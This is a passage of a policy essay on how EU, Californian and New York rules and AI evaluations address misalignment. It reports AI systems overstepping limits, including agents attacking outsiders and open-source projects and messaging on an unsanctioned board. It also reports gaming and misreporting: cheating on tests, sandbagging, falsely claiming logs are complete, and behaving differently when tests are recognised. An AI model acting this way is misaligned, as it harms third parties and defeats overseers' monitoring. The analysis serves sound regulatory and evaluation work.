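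The checklist is a recommendation, so a developer that departs from one item has presumably not breached the code for that reason alone. It draws on practice in other industries, where companies have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. The Commission could not draw on similar experience to interpret "misalignment with human intent", because no industry has an established practice for measuring it. A developer could satisfy every item on a list about responsibilities and still release a badly misaligned model.

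### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes its predecessor, SB 1047, as a stricter version that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed an amended version in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act closely follows California's law but differs in a few important ways.

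Both laws place their main duties on large frontier developers, which they define by computing power and revenue. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. The subject closest to alignment is the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the developer uses it internally.

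When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. This duty matters for alignment because a model could act against its developer's wishes before it is released.

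Neither state requires a developer to show that a model's risk is acceptable before release. A framework could commit the developer only to assessing each model "case by case" and still count as describing an approach. The RAISE Act, in the version on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which gives an official slightly better grounds for rejecting an empty document.

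The honesty rules are the more enforceable part of both laws. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. A prosecutor can check a statement against internal records without deciding how safe a model should be. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that believed a poor evaluation might avoid liability.

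### Catastrophic risk and the model that deceives its developer

Almost everything in the two statutes depends on the term "catastrophic risk". Both define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

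The numbers make the definition much easier to apply than "misalignment". The comparison with human crimes relies on an existing standard, as the EU code does with lawlessness, but crimes such as murder and theft usually require intent, and the statutes include no test for courts to decide what a model intended. The words "single incident" also leave a large gap. If an agent wrongly deleted the files of 100,000 customers in separate episodes, the total loss could exceed $1 billion without any one episode coming close to that amount.

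Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, which is the closest either law comes to regulating a propensity. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but it need not injure anyone. A loss of control without such deception or catastrophic harm counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither statute defines "loss of control."

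Suppose a developer's own coding agent switches off a logging tool to finish a task faster, then reports that the logs are complete. The agent has deceived the developer and defeated its monitoring, and nobody was testing for this behaviour. The developer still has to decide whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It might reasonably decide that a false report about one log doesn't, while another developer might see a warning about what the agent would do with more access. Either view is consistent with the statute, and if the developer takes the milder one, the state will probably never hear about the incident.

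The exception for evaluations is sensible, because without it developers would have to report every successful test for deception, and some might stop testing. But it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, so deception that turned up by accident in a test of hacking skill could still have to be reported.

The reporting periods differ considerably, and so do the events that start the clock.

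| Event | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic | 72 hours, if the harm is catastrophic |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic | 72 hours, if the harm is catastrophic |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from loss of control, unauthorised access to the weights or a catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same conditions |
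| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | No separate entry | 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |

Both states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's 72-hour period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding.

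The wording of a law can affect whether an AI incident must be reported. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, but that future ones may not be.

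The answer is less clear under California's wording. A break-in at another company isn't a critical safety incident unless the harm is catastrophic or the event fits another part of the definition. A lawyer could argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls by talking to each other when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that using an unsanctioned channel isn't a "deceptive technique", and that the episode did not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe.

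Both statutes identify the developer, the documents it must publish and the official who receives its reports. Both provide for civil penalties, and New York's expressly applies them to a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Of the five parts of the test, both statutes are weakest on the command, because the developer writes most of it. New York may be able to improve on this because the RAISE Act creates a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services and provides for rulemaking.

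### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt both statutes, meaning override them with federal law, but as of August 2026 comparable federal duties existed only in bills. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) describes two of these bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it received a report of a serious incident.

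Under the state laws, the state agency may let developers follow the incident-reporting standards in a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's, if the federal standards are at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also violates the state law. Developers would still have to publish a framework and comply with it, because the option covers only incident reports. A federal statute that pre-empted the state laws could remove those duties as well. Whether developers then had more or fewer obligations would depend on what Congress put in their place.

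### Review without published criteria

The federal government has meanwhile acted without a new statute. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". In it, he directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy reports that the White House now intends to keep the framework secret.

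The security case for such a review is fairly strong, and De Mooy, a critic of the process, accepts much of it. Models with advanced cyber capabilities have both civilian and military or criminal uses, and governments have reviewed such dual-use technologies before release for decades. Some of the technical detail should stay classified, since a full account of what the reviewers test could help an attacker.

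De Mooy objects that this justifies keeping the tests secret but not the rules. Export controls have long combined public rules with secret tests. The government published encryption thresholds, stated as key length in bits, so companies could work out whether the controls applied to them, but kept its assessment methods classified. She thinks the government could likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review of an AI model. A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the model will be reviewed.

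De Mooy raises four other matters on which a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to get an answer. The first is how long a review can last. The order allows up to 30 days but doesn't specify when the period starts, what justifies an extension, or what happens when time runs out. She would let the model go ahead by default at that point unless the government invoked a specific legal power. She also wants published criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that get early access, and a way for developers to appeal, with written reasons. Finally, she wants the public to get figures at least yearly on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

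Participation is formally voluntary, because an executive order can't create a new licensing system unless Congress has already granted the power to do so. But developers have good reason to cooperate. In the eight weeks after the order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted rollout. De Mooy suspects that developers comply because they expect resisting to be worse for them.

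In the Fable 5 suspension, the government had a powerful sanction and an expert reviewer, but no published rule that a developer could follow or a court could apply. De Mooy notes that Anthropic's customers discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier. It is also publicly unclear whether the reviewers look at a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and if they don't, the review is not an alignment requirement.

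De Mooy wrote an opinion article in August, when the framework was only just due. The government may have better reasons for its decisions than she could see, but outsiders cannot check while the criteria stay secret.

### Frameworks that the author can change

Some developers wrote their own frameworks long before these laws. The state laws now require large developers to follow whatever their frameworks contain, so the quality of those frameworks matters a great deal. CSET, drawing on assessments of company practice up to 2025, reported that almost no companies had defined thresholds for acceptable risk.

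A company can easily withdraw a safety commitment that it alone controls, even a precise one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risk as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible, because a pause by one careful developer may achieve little if a less careful one carries on.

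SB 53 was already in force by then, and it allows changes of this kind. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A developer therefore violates the duty to comply with its framework if it breaks a promise, but not if it withdraws the promise first. New York's penalties for breaching a framework may even encourage developers to promise less, although the requirement to describe their practices "in detail" works against this.

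The EU code gives an outsider a little more influence. A signatory has to keep its framework at least state of the art and justify its risk criteria to the AI Office. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* also reports the Office's position that developers may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence and procedures. Under these clauses, a developer counts only the risk that its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. A signatory that wanted to relax its safeguards because a rival had caught up would have to meet those conditions, whatever its own framework allowed.

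## Evaluations as a legal requirement

The EU code, the state laws and the developers' own frameworks all rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities, propensities or safeguards. Without them, a developer would have little to put in a risk assessment. But a legal requirement only to "evaluate the model" is easy to satisfy, because a developer could ask an early version of the model ten easy questions, grade the answers generously and report a pass.

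### What the duty must specify

A usable rule specifies which version of the model the developer tests, which tools and how much computing power the model gets, how many times the test runs, how hard the testers try to bring out the behaviour, how they score it, and what they report, because changing any of these can turn a fail into a pass.

Developers keep several versions of a model, including some without refusal training or filters. Testing the public version may reveal little about a copy with its safeguards removed. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* handles this fairly well by defining "the model" to include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use.

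An agent's score also depends on how long it is allowed to work. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changed both the capability it measured and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous capability could stop the test early, so the rule needs to set a minimum computing budget.

A developer that can stop testing at any time can also game the number of runs by stopping after a lucky streak. But the rule doesn't have to set one number for every test. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps running where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. A rule could allow this if the developer filed its stopping criterion before the first run.

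Evaluations are hard to score because models sometimes cheat. AISI gave five models hacking exercises in which they had to find hidden strings by permitted means. All five sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions instead, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Counting a string obtained by cheating as a success makes the model look more capable than counting it as a failure. The cheating is also evidence about the model's propensities, which a pass mark alone wouldn't show. Testers can't leave the scoring to the model, because AISI found that models that acknowledged such actions often described them as allowed.

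Finally, an outsider can't check a percentage without the number of runs, the runs the testers discarded and their reasons for discarding them, the exact instructions, and a list of the active safeguards.

### Appendix 3 of the EU code

Appendix 3 of the code covers most of these matters, but it mainly sets standards of quality and gives few numbers. It applies to the full risk assessment a developer carries out before release, but not to the lighter tests developers run along the way. The appendix requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts.

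Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. A developer might demonstrate it with large samples, statistical significance tests, reruns under varied conditions, close reading of transcripts, and precautions against the test appearing in the training data.

External validity means that the test results are a useful proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer may show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. This is a weak point because a developer can document a large difference without trying to reduce it.

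Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A developer could show this by citing a third party that repeated the test, or by securely giving the AI Office enough material to repeat it.

The code offers all these methods as examples, so no single one is compulsory. If a developer ran a test 20 times, the AI Office could object that the sample was too small, but it would have to argue from general scientific practice. The appendix is more specific about evaluation teams. It suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations and lists qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience. They must also have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

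The appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do, or the full range of its behaviour. At a minimum, testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and must give the model tools and software like those it will have in use. These requirements are compatible when testing capabilities but less so when testing propensities, because testers looking for a rare bad tendency have to search for situations that provoke it, and those situations are seldom typical of ordinary use.

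Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them. The code's main example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to seem less capable. Some of the techniques in the appendix could help. For example, if a model conceals an ability, brief further training on the task may reveal it, because the training rewards success directly. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which suggests that nobody has settled on one. The listed techniques are less useful against the opposite deception, in which a model behaves better than usual because it has recognised the test.

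In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports with the elicitation requirement. Three developers described relevant work, and the entry for the other five was "Not Mentioned".

| Developer and model | What the developer reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Varied computing budgets in cyber, weapons and alignment tests; tools; repeated improvement of prompts; a version without refusals for weapons tests |
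| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts at cyber tasks; tools; special training and prompting, without details of which tests used them |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts at cyber tasks; 50 retries in tests of deceptive alignment; supporting software and tools |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Not mentioned |

The comparison shows that an outsider could not tell whether five companies had tested their models thoroughly. It doesn't show that they broke a rule. A developer may have done work that it didn't report, some of the models, such as DeepSeek's R1, came out before the code did, and the AI Office could not yet enforce anything. Even the three better entries mostly concern capabilities. Google DeepMind's also covers tests for deceptive alignment, but none of the three presents its methods as a precaution against a model that deceives its testers.

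### Capability tests and propensity tests

A capability test measures whether a model can do something when it tries, and a few clear successes are enough to show that it can. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The models started without login credentials and were told to gain administrative control of part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with one further GPT-6 Astra run lost to an infrastructure fault.

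Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the other models' successes because they show only that Sol could not do the task with that software and budget. AISI notes that better software, more money or human guidance could improve results. The successes also need qualification, because a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. This flaw in internal validity means the test showed what they could do from partly inside the network. The network also had no human defenders, which limits external validity.

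A propensity test measures what a model does when it has a choice, so the testers can't order it to misbehave. Zero Energy doesn't show whether Astra would attack a network on its own initiative, because AISI told it to attack. Likewise, a developer could not cite Astra's good conduct in routine coding as proof that the model couldn't break into a company.

The results therefore support different duties. A dangerous capability can justify strict security even if the model behaves perfectly, because a thief or a malicious user could direct it. A bad propensity is a reason to restrict what the model may do unsupervised, even if nobody misuses it. (The level at which either result should trigger a duty is a separate question.)

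### The Astra simulation

AISI designed its best-known propensity test after an accident in one of its own cyber exercises, which it ran 122 times across several models in July 2026. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack, but OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access.

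*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) recreated this kind of situation without a real internet connection. The model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise, previous attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The study is an example of a fairly complete specification.

| Matter to specify | AISI's choice |
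|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra before its public release, at maximum reasoning effort, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off |
| Tools | Simulated tools, with responses that another AI model (mainly Claude Opus 5) made up |
| Runs | 100 scenarios, five runs of each, at most 200 turns per run |
| Elicitation | Scenarios of a kind likely to bring out the behaviour, most of them starting from a summary of failed attempts |
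| Scoring | AI judges, whose instructions researchers refined and checked against human review |
| Reporting | The share of runs that reached each stage of an attack, with limitations and sample scenarios |

At the most serious stage, the model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that had no part in the exercise. Astra reached this stage in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could go further, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

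The classifiers that AISI switched off are filters designed to block hacking before it starts. Switching them off makes sense if the aim is to measure the model's own tendency, because a filter that blocked every attack would hide that tendency. But Souly and colleagues think the filters would probably have stopped much of this behaviour, so 29.2% is not the failure rate of the product OpenAI sells. A regulator who wanted that figure would need a second test with the filters on. Appendix 3 requires developers to test how well their safeguards work, including against people who try to defeat them.

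The wording of the instructions made a large difference. AISI took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour and added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If a rule left the wording to the developer, the developer could cut its reported failure rate from 52% to 8% by adding one sentence. The lower figure is valid for users who write careful instructions, but the report should include both.

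The scoring also involved a judgement that a court might question. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A developer could argue that the testers had authorised the attack. AISI's contrary view is stronger, because the reply was generic and Astra sometimes noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. But the rule should define in advance what counts as permission, so that the two sides don't have to argue about it afterwards.

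The study supports the claim that Astra, without its filters and under pressure in a hacking exercise, sometimes attacks outsiders it wasn't told to attack, and does so more often than Sol. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because AISI chose the scenarios to provoke it. It also doesn't show that Astra is worse aligned than Sol in general, since Sol did worse in OpenAI's simulation of coding work. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, Astra had 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks and Sol had 73, but Astra had more flags for searching for credentials. The total number of flags can therefore fall while one kind of misbehaviour becomes more common.

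A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same evaluation for eight models. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and Sol in 7%. The other four were at 1% or below, including GPT-5.5 at zero. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles. Opus 5, which had a rate of 1%, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A rule based only on the rate would treat these two models as about equally safe, although a more skilled successor to GPT-5.5 might get past the obstacles.

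The same investigation suggests that asking a model what it would do, though a cheaper test of propensity, would mislead developers, because a dangerous agent could give excellent answers. AISI resumed the July incident in simulation with seven models. Six of them frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs even after AISI had added an explicit instruction not to attack to its summary of earlier work.

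### How many clean runs are enough

The 3/*n* rule comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a model fails at a true rate of *p* and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing *n* runs with no failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 runs with no failures. If one run fails, the developer needs about 47,000 runs in total.

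This is expensive for long tasks but could be done. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs in Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $5 million. A limit of 1 in 10,000 might still be too loose. If users gave the model a million tasks a day, the limit would allow 100 failures a day.

The larger problem is that runs are rarely independent. AISI ran each of its scenarios five times, and a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably behave well in it again. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

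effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If a model has no failures in 500 runs, five for each of 100 scenarios, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6% when ρ is 0. When ρ is 0.5, the 500 runs are equivalent to about 167 independent runs, and the bound is 1.8%. When ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 100, and the bound is 3%.

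Repeating the same scenarios more times barely lowers the bound. If a developer ran 100 scenarios 300 times each, the 30,000 runs would be worth only about 200 independent runs with ρ at 0.5. The bound would be 1.5%, which is 150 times the 1 in 10,000 that the simple formula gives. A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate ρ from the results, so a rule would have to set an assumed value for ρ or a minimum number of distinct scenarios. Even distinct scenarios may miss the same failures if one program wrote them all, as in AISI's study.

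AISI's main comparison still holds after the correction. If all 500 runs were independent, sampling error would put Astra's rate between about 25% and 33%. If the study had in effect only 100 independent observations, Astra's range would be 20% to 38% and Sol's would be roughly 3% to 13%. These ranges still don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Increasing the sample size does not make a test representative. OpenAI's simulation produced about 6 serious flags per 10,000 tasks for Astra, while AISI's produced more than 2,900 attacks per 10,000 runs. The two tests used different tasks and counted different things, which matters far more than sampling error. A rule that set a maximum failure rate would first have to define the mix of tasks, and the mix in real use changes whenever customers use the model for new kinds of work.

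### Does evaluation awareness defeat propensity tests?

Critics of propensity tests have a more basic objection, which is that a model may know it is in a test. The argument runs as follows:

1. A propensity test is evidence about real use only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use.
2. Frontier models can often recognise a test.
3. A model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it.
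4. Testers can't reliably tell from the results when this has happened.
5. So a good result doesn't show that the model will behave well in real use.

There is strong evidence that models recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). In 2026, AISI put an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took precautions to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. In the supply-chain simulation, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model in less than 10%.

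*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognizes a test may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Astra's 89% may be an example of the second case, which would mean its real tendency to attack is lower than the test suggests.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and it attacked most often. Its successors attacked rarely or never, but they suspected a test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at spotting the test. Because both explanations fit the same excellent scores, this is the strongest evidence that a good score does not by itself show that a model is aligned.

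The argument concerns only good results, so it doesn't make all propensity tests useless. A bad result keeps much of its value as evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Astra broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real, and it often attacked while unsure whether they were. Its claims about the simulation were also unreliable. It once dismissed a string as fake because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A regulator could likewise refuse to accept "the model knew it was a test" as a defence.

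Good results need more support, and more realistic tests are one way to provide it. AISI let the model running its simulation go back and correct mistakes after Astra noticed them, and gave that model tools for details it had been getting wrong. Even so, Astra usually concluded that the results were fabricated. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes methods that start from real use instead. One replays an agent's actual work and adds the test at the end. Another takes the openings of real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. Models suspect a test in these continued conversations about as often as they do in ordinary traffic.

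Replayed data covers only situations that have already occurred, and a regulator may care most about ones that haven't. The task itself can also arouse suspicion, even in realistic surroundings. A hacking exercise looks like a test however well the testers simulate the network, and so does a conveniently unguarded password.

Testers can also look for awareness inside the model, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds on earlier studies that probed and steered this awareness. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to tell from a model's internal activations whether it is processing a test or real use. Steering changes those activations so that the model is less inclined to treat the situation as a test. If testers then repeat the evaluation and the failure rate rises sharply, the original good result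 was probably misleading.

The method is uncertain because a probe may respond to something that tends to accompany tests, such as tidy formatting, and steering may damage the model's behaviour in other ways. It also requires access to activations, which Appendix 3 provides for only "as appropriate". Still, a law could require developers to report an awareness rate beside every propensity result. Setting a maximum for the awareness a model expresses in writing would be risky, because a developer could meet the limit by training the model to stop writing that it may be in a test.

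Monitoring after release avoids much of the problem because it covers real use, on a large enough scale to reveal rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would be hard to find before release, but it should occur about 100 times in a million tasks. By then, however, the harm may already have happened. Monitors can also miss failures. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

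## Thresholds that trigger a duty

A test result has legal effect only when a rule attaches a consequence to it. Rules do this with thresholds, which are the values or conditions that bring a model under a rule or trigger a further duty. Coverage thresholds determine which developers and models have duties. Action thresholds determine when a developer that already has duties must add safeguards or hold a model back. Lawmakers can base coverage thresholds on a rough measure that a developer can calculate before the model exists. Action thresholds depend on what the finished model can do or tends to do, so weaknesses in the evaluations make these thresholds less reliable.

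### Which models the rules cover

The EU and California both use thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶, ten times as many, and puts its heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

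For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both limits. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, so the EU presumption applies but California's law does not. A model trained on that text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's limit.

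A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. A regulator can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran, without testing the model. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. This link matters because the Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) puts it, and uses compute only as a proxy for them.

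The 10²⁵ threshold becomes a worse substitute for capability over time. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and only a handful of models were above the threshold when the Act passed. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. But they cite estimates that hundreds of models will be above the threshold within a few years. One developer can have many models, but hundreds would probably come from more than 15 developers. The AI Office would then have to spread its staff over many models that were no longer near the frontier.

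Raising the limit to 10²⁶ would only postpone the problem. A compute threshold also misses some models a regulator should care about, because better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. AISI found that a model can also achieve more if it has longer to reason about each task, which doesn't change its training compute.

The drafters want the Commission to update the compute threshold, consider thresholds based on other factors, including capabilities, and give developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. The last idea seems particularly sensible, because compute works well as a first filter and a developer that thinks its model is ordinary has the best evidence to prove it. The question still matters because the July 2026 amendments left the duties for the largest models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

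A revenue limit spares small companies the cost of compliance, and an official can check it against a company's accounts. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and no customers could release a frontier model and escape California's heavier duties until its revenue passed the limit. The EU code lets a small signatory put less detail in its Model Report but still requires it to write one. This is probably the better approach, since a small company can also create the risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

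If the law covers a developer unnecessarily, the harm is fairly small, mostly extra paperwork. But an action threshold in the wrong place could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one onto it.

### When a covered model needs more safeguards

Measure 4.1 of the EU code requires risk tiers that are measurable and based on capabilities. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so the developer always has to describe the next level of danger, and the safeguards for it, before the model gets there.

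OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses levels in a similar way. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that it was the company's first public model at High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. If Critical is the framework's top level, OpenAI has no cybersecurity level above its best models, and the code would require it to define one.

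Companies usually compare test results with capability thresholds but do not estimate the actual risk, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The EU code requires both. Even so, a developer can fill in every required heading without making anything safe. METR (2025) published a sample framework with risk tiers, based mainly on the code, but warned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

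A rule could instead limit the probability of harm, which is closer to what the public cares about. The code lets developers express a risk as a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damage in euros. Suppose a developer wanted to estimate how many extra biological attacks its model would cause:

extra attacks per year = attempts per year × increase in each attempt's chance of success

If five groups tried each year and the model raised each group's chance of success by one percentage point, the expected number of extra attacks would be 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. But nobody knows either input well, and if each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 0.006 to 0.45. A legal limit of 0.1 would fall well inside that range, so a developer could meet it by choosing slightly more optimistic inputs. For a model that acts on its own initiative,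 the developer would also have to estimate the probability that the model would choose to do harm, which is even harder.

A capability tier depends only on whether the model can do a certain thing, not on these inputs. Testers have a reasonable chance of determining whether it can.

### Why propensity is optional in the tiers

A model's capabilities limit the harm it can do. A model that can't break into a well-defended network can't do it on a criminal's orders or on its own initiative, so a single tier covers both dangers. Capabilities are also easier to test than propensities. METR (2026) focused on capabilities in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol because it thought they limited the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from current models more than alignment did. It expected alignment to become more important as capabilities improved.

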